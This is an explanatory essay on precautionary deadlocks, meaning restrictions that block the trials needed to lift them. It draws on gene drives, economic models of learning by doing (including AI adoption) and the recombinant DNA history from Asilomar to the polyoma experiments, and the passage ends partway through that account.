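# Precautionary deadlocks: when a ban on experiments blocks the evidence needed to lift it

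## How a ban can block its own evidence

A precautionary deadlock is a restriction that prevents anyone from gathering the evidence an authority requires before lifting it. Such deadlocks can arise wherever a technology is new, the feared harm is serious and nobody yet knows how likely that harm is. There are possible examples in genetic engineering, climate research, work on dangerous pathogens and artificial intelligence. Authorities usually justify the restriction with some form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require governments to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful.

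Gene-drive mosquitoes are a current example. A gene drive is engineered DNA that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, so it can spread a trait such as resistance to the malaria parasite through a wild population. The US National Academies concluded in 2016 that laboratory results alone could not justify releasing such organisms, and that researchers would also have to work in the field. Yet Lanzaro and Kormos, who both belong to one of the groups preparing a first small field trial in Africa, reported in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?* (2025) that none of those groups had obtained permission. In 2026 the malaria researcher Fredros Okumu was still urging African countries to test the technology for themselves (*As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, Think Global Health).

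### Three conditions

A deadlock in the strict sense exists only when all of the following hold:

1. The restriction ends only when someone produces evidence of safety.
2. The restriction covers the activity that would produce this evidence.
3. No other source (laboratory work, computer models, a safer stand-in, experience abroad, the passage of time) can supply evidence that the authority will accept.

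Take any one of them away and the deadlock dissolves, even if the ban stays.

A ban can create this kind of deadlock only if lifting it requires evidence. If a parliament forbids a practice because its members think it wrong in itself, the ban does not depend on data, and opponents have to argue with them about values. A moratorium with a fixed expiry date also avoids the deadlock, because it ends on that date whether or not anyone has learned anything.

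An exemption for trials also removes the deadlock. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until it has satisfied the regulator, but it may give the drug to volunteers under supervision to find out what it does. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, counts the resulting "drug lag" as a real harm, since patients go without treatments that would have helped them. But the company can still get the evidence, even if the process is slow and expensive.

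The remaining way out is to get the evidence from a substitute that the ban does not cover, and much of the practical argument is about whether one exists. Whether a greenhouse or a computer model can replace an open-field trial depends partly on the science and partly on what the authority has decided to accept. An authority can therefore create a deadlock by raising its standard of proof, or end one by lowering it, without changing the ban.

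### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has no agreed text. Its many formulations differ on how grave the possible harm must be, what type of evidence counts, how forceful the response should be, and who has to prove what (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023, *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*).

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 UN conference on environment and development. They agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Those who want a restriction must still point to a threat, but they don't have to prove that the harm will happen. The declaration leaves open whether to impose the restriction. *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis of potentially risky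 experiments on pathogens, notes that the Rio version would not necessarily rule such experiments out.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof to the proposer. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature holds that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The *Wingspread Statement*, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, also places this burden on the proponent, and drops the Rio Declaration's restriction to serious or irreversible damage. Moderate versions, which Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar find most often in legal texts, treat a possible grave harm as a reason for taking precautions, but not as a justification for every precaution regardless of its drawbacks.

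In the European Union, the burden of proof varies. Consumers and their associations must in most cases show that a product on the market is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy. When an authority takes a precautionary measure, it may instead ask the producer to prove that the product is not dangerous, but it must decide this case by case.

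A ban creates a deadlock when it requires a proposer to prove safety but also forbids the tests that could prove it. Reversing the burden of proof does not cause a deadlock by itself, since drug companies have carried that burden for decades and still bring drugs to market.

### Wildavsky on trial without error

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal *American Scientist*, the political scientist Wildavsky (1979) set out what became a standard argument against demanding safety in advance. The letter is dated 1 April 1979, days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Wildavsky wanted to explain why the accident did not refute his earlier article, which argued that refusing all risk is the riskiest course.

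Wildavsky argues that people learn when experience exposes their mistakes, so a rule of "No trials without guarantees against errors" stops them from learning. On this view, safety accumulates because first models are rarely reliable and later ones improve after users find the faults. With fewer trials, more faults remain. Anyone who tries to anticipate a danger has to draw on experience or theory, and Wildavsky comes closest to describing a deadlock when he writes, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." People can theorize about possible harms endlessly, and ruling them out one by one is very expensive. A ban on trials therefore leaves in place the conjectures that justified it.

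Burnett (2009), in *Understanding the Precautionary Principle and Its Threat to Human Welfare*, cites a blunter version that Wildavsky published later, which holds that the only way to prove a negative is to show that the act would contradict the laws of nature. This is a weak objection to precaution in general, because regulators can ask for the degree of confidence that scientists ordinarily require before they accept a result. That standard may be too demanding in a particular case, but a good trial can meet it.

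In the letter, Wildavsky recommended a balance between anticipation, which means preventing harms before they occur, and resilience, the capacity to recover from harms that nobody foresaw. Wildavsky argued that society should guard against the most likely and most dangerous possibilities and keep resources in reserve for the rest. In a 1988 book, Wildavsky described trial and error as a way of deliberately taking on small dangers to avoid or lessen big ones.

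How widely the argument applies depends on whether the dangers are small. One of Wildavsky's examples is the steam engine, which could never have passed a safety test in advance. A burst boiler killed people nearby, but engineers could still build a better one. Some technologies can do harm over a much wider area when they fail.

### Sunstein on paralysis

Sunstein makes a different objection. He argues that the strong principle, taken literally, gives no guidance. It requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation carries risks too. It may keep a beneficial product off the market, as with the drug lag, or push people towards a dangerous substitute, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It also costs money, which can harm health because poorer people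 tend to be less healthy. The principle therefore forbids every course of action, including inaction.

The dispute over arsenic in American drinking water illustrates this. Tightening the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year. At worst, the old limit was causing more than 100 deaths a year, but the new one might have prevented as few as six. Estimates of the regulatory spending that leads to one additional death, through lost income, ranged from $7 million to $50 million. At those rates, the stricter limit could itself have caused between four and nearly thirty deaths a year. Sunstein does not vouch for any of these estimates. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe them, because a principle triggered by possible harm then weighs against both limits.

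The arsenic case also shows how this paralysis differs from a deadlock. People had been drinking the water for years, and researchers were free to study them, but regulators lacked a rule for choosing between two risks. In a deadlock, a regulator who follows Sunstein's advice and weighs the risks on both sides will still have no data on a technology that nobody has been allowed to try.

Sunstein's explanation of the strong principle's appeal does apply here. People attend to the dangers that are "on screen" and overlook the rest. They can easily picture a field trial going wrong, but the harm from staying ignorant is harder to see, especially when the existing harm is familiar. Malaria, for example, killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures that Okumu cites. Sunstein has since become less hostile to the principle, and Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar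 note that a 2021 work accepts that the principle has a role.

### What defenders of precaution answer

Defenders can first reply that both critics target the strong version of the principle. Sunstein calls the weak version unobjectionable. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out an intermediate position. It says that officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and compare the disadvantages of acting with those of not acting. Their measures should be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and should not aim at zero risk. They should also consider milder alternatives to a ban, such as tighter controls or reduced exposure. The Communication adds that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others.

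Under the Commission's approach, precautionary measures are provisional but have no fixed end date. They last for as long as the science remains incomplete or inconclusive and the risk seems too high. Because this rule alone would lead to deadlock, the Commission adds a duty to continue research. It cites a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, which requires governments that act on insufficient evidence to seek the information they lack. Tight budgets and political priorities do not excuse excessive delay. This is a good but incomplete answer to Wildavsky, because the duty to do research does not require governments to permit field trials. A government could fulfil it for years with laboratory work and still not obtain the evidence it says it needs.

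The other reply, that some trials cannot be undone, is harder to answer. Wildavsky's small dangers stay small only if the experiment stays contained, and a gene drive is designed to spread. Issues in Science and Technology's *Gene Drives* asks how regulators should evaluate a field trial that might become the equivalent of a full-scale release. According to *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* (2023), insecticide might stop a small, ecologically confined release, but no genetic method for recalling a drive has been adequately tested in living organisms. For such trials, the reasons for banning the experiment are nearly the same as the reasons for banning the technology.

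Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss some philosophers who base the precautionary principle on the idea that it is wrong to impose grave risks on people who have not agreed to them. On this view, playing Russian roulette with someone else's head is unacceptable even at odds of one in many millions. If that is the reason for precaution, making a trial smaller is not enough to make it permissible, and the organisers also need the agreement of the people who live where it happens.

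So a restriction can meet all three conditions and still be right. Calling it a deadlock describes how it works but leaves open whether the missing evidence is worth the risk of getting it. Economists have built formal models for making that comparison.

### Four restrictions that people confuse

Arguments about a "ban" or a "moratorium" often run together restrictions that have very different effects on evidence.

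| Restriction | What people may still do | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Run trials, short of sale or general release | Trials can supply it, so there is no deadlock |
| Ban on trials | Laboratory work, modelling, waiting | Deadlock, unless one of these is good enough |
| Ban on funding | Whatever they can pay for from other sources | It may come late, or from parties with a stake in the result |
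| Permission that exists on paper but never comes | Apply, and wait for a decision | The same gap as under a ban on trials, with no formal ban to repeal |

Gene drives belong in the last row. Activists asked the UN biodiversity meeting of December 2016 for a ban, but delegates declined and only urged caution in testing, according to Krisch's *UN Rejects Calls for Moratorium on Gene Drive Research*. Two years later, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention called for a "precautionary approach" to releases, with decisions based on case-by-case risk assessment, according to *Regulation of Synthetic Biology*. Neither decision prohibits a field trial. Lanzaro and Kormos blame the lack of permission on overlapping guidelines, uncertainty about who has the authority to decide, and a habit of judging small confined trials by the risks of deployment across a continent. This is the developers'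 view, and opponents would say the caution is deserved. Lanzaro and Kormos want national regulators to reach a timely "Go/No Go" decision. That remedy fits their diagnosis, and even a refusal would give applicants a decision they could answer.

The same questions apply to any restriction of this type, whether on gene splicing in the 1970s or on artificial intelligence in 2026:

- What exactly did the authority restrict: use, trials, money, or nothing on paper?
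- What evidence was missing, and had anyone stated in advance which results would lead to which decision?
- Could a safer source have supplied that evidence?
- If a trial had gone wrong, could anyone have stopped it or reversed its effects?
- Did anyone try staged testing, in which each larger trial depends on the one before it meeting criteria set in advance, and what did the results change?

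## When a small trial is worth its risk

A trial is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision that follows. Economists define the value of information as the expected gain from deciding with it rather than without it. If officials would make the same decision about a ban whatever a trial found, the result has no value to them, even if the trial is safe and free.

Suppose a technology in full use brings a benefit of 1 per period. There is a probability µ that it is harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 5 per period. The expected net gain per period is then 1 − 5µ, so a regulator who can learn nothing more should go ahead if µ is below 0.20 and refuse if it is higher. At µ = 0.25, the expected loss is 0.25 per period, so the regulator should refuse.

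Suppose that a laboratory offers a free test before one period of use. A perfect test would be worth 0.75, because the regulator could go ahead in the 75% of cases in which the technology is safe. A test that detects harm half the time, and never raises a false alarm, is worth 0.25. After a clean result, µ falls to 0.14 and the regulator goes ahead. But if the test detects harm only one time in ten, a clean result lowers µ only to 0.23. The regulator would still refuse, so the test is worth nothing, as is any test in this example that detects harm less than a quarter of the time.

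Before a trial, officials can write a decision rule that states which results will lead to which decision. If they cannot name a result that would make them lift the restriction, they have no reason to ask for the trial.

### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Two papers published in 1974 showed economists a precise reason to delay irreversible decisions, because a decision-maker who commits now cannot act on anything learned later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about permanently converting natural environments to other uses, and Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" in investment decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step.

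The effect can reverse a decision even when the technology has a positive expected gain. Suppose the benefit and damage are the same as before, µ is 0.15, and there are two periods, with gains in the second counting for 0.9 of gains in the first. Adopting at once brings an expected 0.25 in each period, or 0.475 in total after weighting. Suppose also that adoption is irreversible, and that if the technology is harmful, laboratory work during the first period has a 50% chance of detecting it. A regulator who waits, and then adopts only if the laboratory finds no harm, gains nothing in the first period but expects a weighted 0.495 from the second, which is slightly better than adopting at once. If adoption were reversible, the regulator could adopt at once, withdraw the technology if the laboratory found harm, and expect 0.745.

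This argument depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive "with time independently of the development decision itself", which is learning by waiting. The argument changes if people can learn about harm only by using the technology, which is learning by doing. In the example, a regulator who waited would lose a period of benefits and learn nothing, so µ would still be 0.15 in the second period.

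Computer scientists study a similar problem called "apple tasting". A learner has to sort good apples from bad ones, but can find out whether an apple is good only by accepting it and taking a bite. The learner therefore discovers any bad apple it accepts, but may go on rejecting a good kind of apple because it never tastes one. To avoid this, a good strategy accepts some apples that look doubtful. The comparison applies only to trials that would do little harm if they failed. A government may not get a second chance with a technology that spreads by itself.

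Keeping an option open still has value when learning comes from acting. The published version of Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-option value* (1987) reports that this value stays positive under different assumptions about learning, a result it calls "surprisingly robust". The article distinguishes this value from the net benefit of leaving a site undeveloped, which can be negative. Irreversibility is therefore always a reason to wait, but the value of what a trial would reveal may outweigh it.

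### Gans's model of learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans modelled this trade-off for artificial intelligence after a 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The algebra in his draft paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), is not specific to AI. A regulator chooses the scale of use x in the first period, from 0 (none) to 1 (full use). Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The regulator detects a harmful technology with probability x, so a trial at half scale has an even chance of revealing the harm. There are no false alarms. Gains in the second period are multiplied by a discount factor δ.

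If a trial at scale x shows no harm, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that the technology is harmful:

µ(1 − x) / (µ(1 − x) + 1 − µ)

Consider first a reversible trial. The regulator withdraws the technology if harm appears. If none appears, the regulator goes on to full use, provided that the new probability is low enough. The expected value of the trial is

x(b − µd) + δ × max{0, (1 − µx)b − µ(1 − x)d}

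The first term is the gain or loss during the trial. The second is the discounted gain from going ahead after a clean result, and it is zero if the regulator would refuse anyway. With b = 1, d = 5, δ = 0.9 and a prior probability of 0.25, the numbers are as follows.

| Scale of trial (x) | Probability of harm after a clean trial | Expected value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
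| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| 0.35 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.43 |

A trial below x = 0.25 exposes people to risk but cannot change the decision, because even a clean result leaves the probability of harm above 0.20. Just above 0.25, a clean result would change the decision, but the trial's expected benefit does not outweigh its expected loss until x reaches about 0.35. A regulator who permits only a token trial out of caution may therefore do worse than one who permits none.

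A full-scale trial reveals everything, and its value is b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b. This is positive when µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 1.9/5.9, or about 0.32. The prospect of learning raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.32. Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 0.46, but the plus sign follows from the draft's own formula for expected value. At µ = 0.40, which is below 0.46, a full trial has an expected loss of 1.00, and what it reveals is worth only 0.54.

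Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy*, concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. In the reversible case, a small trial is never the best choice in the model. Expected value falls as use increases from zero and then rises linearly, so the best choice is either no use or full use. This follows from the assumption that a trial's costs and its chance of revealing harm both grow in proportion to its scale.

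### When nobody can reverse the trial

Suppose now that whatever the regulator permits in the first period must continue in the second. If the trial reveals harm, the regulator can stop further expansion but has to live with the damage at scale x. For trials large enough that a clean result would lead to full use, the expected value becomes

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero when x = 0, because the regulator learns nothing, and zero again when x = 1, because the regulator learns everything but has no decision left to make. In between, a partial trial gives some information and leaves some room to act on it. The best scale is

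x = ½ + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b))

With the same numbers, a regulator facing a 15% chance of harm (µ = 0.15) should start at about 73% of full scale, although without learning the right choice would be full use. At µ = 0.20, the best scale is exactly 50%. Above 0.20, a regulator who could not learn would refuse, but a partial trial is still worthwhile until µ reaches about 0.23. The best scale at that limit is about 41%, and above it the regulator should refuse.

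The draft puts the limit at 0.27. Up to that point, a clean trial at the scale given by the formula would still justify full use. But between 0.23 and 0.27, even the best trial has a negative expected value, so refusing the trial is better.

At µ = 0.25, a full-scale trial has an expected value of 0.43 if the regulator can withdraw the technology. If not, even the best available trial has an expected loss of about 0.11. Two regulators can therefore agree about the benefit, the damage and the odds, and still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about whether anyone could withdraw the technology.

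### How much a small trial can reveal

In Gans's model, a trial at 1% of full scale has a 1% chance of revealing a real harm. Many trials do better because their operators can watch a few users or fields far more closely than anyone watches a whole market. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this advantage. A developer tests an AI system on n users before general release, and the test produces information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the smallest number of users that guarantees an informative result and α is below 1. If α is 0.5, a test on 1% of κ has a 10% chance of producing information.

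The earliest users then contribute the most information, so the best policy always includes some testing when the risk is too high for immediate release. As α approaches zero, a handful of users is enough. A test of any size can be useful, because the regulator knows whether it was informative. In Gans's model, by contrast, a trial that finds no harm could mean that the technology is safe or that the trial missed the harm, and a small trial leaves too much doubt about which is true.

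People who design trials should therefore try to make the chance of detecting harm grow faster than the number of people exposed, for instance by measuring early warning signs instead of waiting for injuries. Gans gives similar advice in a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. The irreversible version of Gans's model supports that advice, as does the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, but the reversible version of Gans's model does not.

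Their result assumes that the developer can withdraw the system after the test, and it leaves out fixed costs. If setting up a test has a fixed cost, in some cases the regulator should neither release the system nor test it. They find that a developer left alone would test on more people than is best for society, because the developer does not bear all the harm. They therefore recommend that a regulator first decide whether a test is necessary, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system.

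### When evidence arrives with time

Gans was responding to Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, who assume learning by waiting. In their model an economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, it does damage in the sectors that use the new technology, and some of them cannot switch back. If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives at a constant rate λ, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each quiet year therefore makes a disaster less likely, and the probability µ declines according to

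dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, and assume that any disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. The probability would then fall to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. They also suppose that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

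A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and faster growth puts so much of the benefit in the distant future that a short delay loses little by comparison. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe the best path as "gradual and typically convex", meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

No deadlock can arise in this model, because evidence accumulates even under a total ban. If evidence came only from use, the same ban would leave the probability at 20% for ever. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed otherwise mostly for simplicity, though they add that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. They suggest experiments in a few sectors as a topic for later work.

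Gans compares the two kinds of learning by asking how each one changes first-period use, relative to a regulator who expects to learn nothing.

| Source of evidence | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | More use | Less, if the regulator would otherwise have adopted; possibly more, if the regulator would otherwise have refused |
| The passage of time | No change | Less, if the regulator would otherwise have adopted; no change, if the regulator would otherwise have refused |

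In this comparison, the prospect of learning is a reason to use the technology less only if adoption is irreversible. A complete pause for the sake of learning also needs a source of evidence other than use, because use stops during the pause. Whether such a source exists depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory results carry over well when the process under study stays the same outside the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A laboratory might show that students can cheat with AI, for example, but not how schools and students will have adapted five years later. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms while it lasts. Anyone who proposes a moratorium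 should therefore be able to say what research will happen during it and which doubts that research could settle.

### Quotas and speed limits

A company that develops a technology usually learns about its dangers before the regulator does, and it may have reasons to continue anyway. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study how to regulate such a company. They assume that the company learns privately as development proceeds, that nobody can reverse development, and that the company would always go at least as far as the regulator would on the same evidence. It might do so because it does not bear all the harm or because it takes a larger share of the gains. The regulator does not know whether or how quickly the company learns, and wants the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

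That policy combines a fixed tax with a hard quota on experimentation. The company pays the tax once to take part and has to stop at the quota. It pays nothing more for each step before then, so it remains free to respond to what it learns. If it stops early because of bad results, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too, since the regulator is more cautious.

The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. When the feared harm is rare and extreme, each stretch of development without a disaster makes the company a little more confident. It may become confident enough to continue when the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a quota, the regulator's losses can grow without limit. If the regulator is also learning, the quota should rise or fall with the regulator's beliefs, not the company's.

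In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by doing and learning by waiting. They keep the assumption that increases in scale are irreversible. In their model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the gain or loss. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks. They also allow the two kinds of evidence to depend on each other, since some side effects become visible only after both wide use and enough time.

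The best guarantee in this setting comes from an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator caps the scale of the technology at the level it would choose if directly in charge, and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The company may go more slowly without penalty, and there is no tax. If private information leads the company to stay below the cap, society does at least as well as it would have at the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adaptive limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The proof assumes a finite number of possible technology levels.

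These results describe the form of a good limit, but not where it should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. If the regulator is pessimistic enough and nothing can be learned by waiting, the best cap is zero at every date, and no evidence ever arrives that could justify raising it. The same is true of Gans's irreversible case when µ is above 0.23. A deadlock can therefore be the right policy, even for a regulator who takes full account of the value of learning.

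### What 300 clean trials cannot exclude

In these models a regulator becomes more confident as use continues without harm. For rare harms, that confidence grows very slowly. Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that the trials are independent of each other. The chance that n trials all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians find the 95% upper limit on p by asking which value would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

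(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per trial is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1 in 100, which is too high to exclude a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe. A technology with that risk would pass 300 trials without incident about 74% of the time. Researchers would need about 3,000 clean trials to exclude it with the same confidence, and about three million to exclude a risk of one in a million.

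Whether a small trial can provide enough evidence depends on how much harm an accident would do. If each use brings 1 unit of benefit and an accident does 5 units of harm, a regulator needs to know only that accidents happen in fewer than one use in five, and about 15 trials without an accident are enough to show that. If an accident does 10,000 units of harm, the rate must be below 1 in 10,000, and showing that takes about 30,000 trials without an accident.

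Running more trials does not help if a trial can itself cause the catastrophe. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per trial, 3,000 trials have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The formula also overstates the evidence, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Three hundred field plots in one valley in one summer share the same weather, so they provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials. A harm that takes ten years to develop will not appear in one-year trials, however many are run.

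Knowing how a catastrophe would happen can supply part of the missing evidence. If several things would have to go wrong in turn, researchers can test each step separately, often with a surrogate experiment, which uses a safer stand-in that shares the relevant property. For example, a dangerous organism might have to escape from a building and then survive outdoors. If 300 tests of each step produce no failures, the upper limit on the probability of each failure is near 1 in 100, and the limit for both together is near 1 in 10,000. The combined limit holds only if the two failures are independent and there is no other route to the same disaster. A single storm could cause both failures by breaking open the building and carrying the organism to a suitable habitat.

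Containment limits the damage a trial can do and gives people time to end it. In Gans's example, making an irreversible trial reversible raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 0.23 to 0.32. But the walls, cages or short time limits that make a trial safe may also remove the conditions in which the harm would appear, making a finding of no harm weaker evidence about open release. Researchers need to understand how the harm would arise to judge what a contained trial has left out.

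## Recombinant DNA: testing the worst case under maximum containment, 1974–1987

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one species and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually joined the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosome. They put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the foreign DNA every time it divided. Many strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so some scientists feared that a harmful new strain might escape from a laboratory and spread.

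The first alarm came in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students wanted to find out whether the virus's DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object to putting a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in people, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

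### A pause with two ways out

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The moratorium was voluntary and was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The second condition mattered because scientists could meet it without evidence from the suspended experiments.

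About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) is a detailed account of the meeting by Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, later in 1975. One working group had to rank the hazards of putting animal and plant genes into bacteria. Its members knew that finding out how hazardous this was would eventually require the experiments they were classing as dangerous. They ranked the hazards anyway, with experiments on random fragments of mammalian DNA in the highest class.

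The meeting settled on containment as the way to resume experiments. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on designing bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside a laboratory, and a group of virus specialists worked late that night on a safer carrier for foreign DNA. On the last morning Brenner asked for a vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed by a large majority, and only four or five people opposed the final statement as a whole. One was James Watson, who had helped call the moratorium but now wanted to end it without such categorical restrictions.

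The participants still ruled out some experiments as too dangerous for any existing laboratory. They agreed that safeguards should be strictest at the start and change as methods improved and the risks became clearer. The moratorium had lasted about seven months. It had delayed discoveries more than products, because the technique had no practical application yet, according to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

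### Guidelines built on conjecture

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They applied to NIH-funded research, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. For each type of experiment, they set a level of physical containment, which depended on the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, which depended on the bacteria. Talbot describes the physical levels in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* as follows.

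| Level | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows into the whole laboratory, not out of it |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through fixed gloves, inside further barriers |

EK1, the lowest level of biological containment, required scientists to use approved plasmids or bacterial viruses with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken K-12 further and give the NIH data on how well it survived. They could, for example, make it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, or make it sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut.

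These levels were based on guesses about the hazards, although they looked precise. The committee that drafted the guidelines settled disagreements by voting, which Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* called "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The more dangerous the committee thought an experiment might be, the harder it was to do that experiment and find out. Work with animal tumour viruses required P4, and few laboratories qualified. In 1977, Time's *Doomsday* described two new P4 facilities in Maryland as almost ready, one in a trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus and the other in former germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick.

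The guidelines were also hard to change. The Asilomar participants had wanted safeguards to change with the evidence, but the guidelines included no procedure for revision. Within six months the NIH could see that they needed it. Fredrickson recalled that they were "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

This was close to a deadlock, but researchers with access to a P4 laboratory were allowed to run many of the suspect experiments. Some of the bills before Congress proposed a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). This could have completed the deadlock, but none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

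In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium, asking Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop all P3 and P4 work for six months while a review board studied the question. The board's members included a nurse, an engineer, a community worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. The board could learn a good deal in six months about what experts thought and how a laboratory worked, but it could not find out whether a bacterium carrying a tumour virus would infect an animal.

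### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, designed experiments to answer that question with polyoma, a mouse virus. Polyoma causes tumours in rodents and infects mice very easily, but it was not known to infect people, so it was a good stand-in for the human tumour virus that people feared. If bacteria carrying polyoma DNA could pass on an infection, mice should catch it, and the scientists could detect even a symptomless infection by testing their blood for antibodies. A comparably safe stand-in is harder to find for pathogens that are dangerous to people.

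The scientists worked under P4 conditions and used a weakened strain of K-12, so an escape would have required both the physical and the biological containment to fail. They could also give mice very large doses of bacteria without exposing anyone outside the laboratory. Each such dose stands in for many accidental exposures, so a negative result is stronger evidence about the risk from each bacterium than the number of mice alone would suggest.

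In May 1977 Ferdinand Mack sued on safety grounds to stop even this experiment, whose purpose was to measure the danger. The government agreed to postpone it while the case was pending. In February 1978 the judge refused to issue an injunction in *Mack v. Califano* (Smith, 1978). Smith found that the NIH's environmental impact statement did represent a "hard look" at research under the guidelines, and also considered that an injunction would delay important scientific information.

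Rowe, Martin and colleagues published the results in two papers in *Science* in March 1979. In the first set of experiments, they inserted one complete copy of the polyoma DNA into a plasmid. Mice did not become infected when they swallowed live bacteria containing this plasmid or were injected with the bacteria. The purified plasmid did not infect them either. But when the scientists cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid, it was infectious again. This control showed that the viral DNA was intact and that the test could detect an infection.

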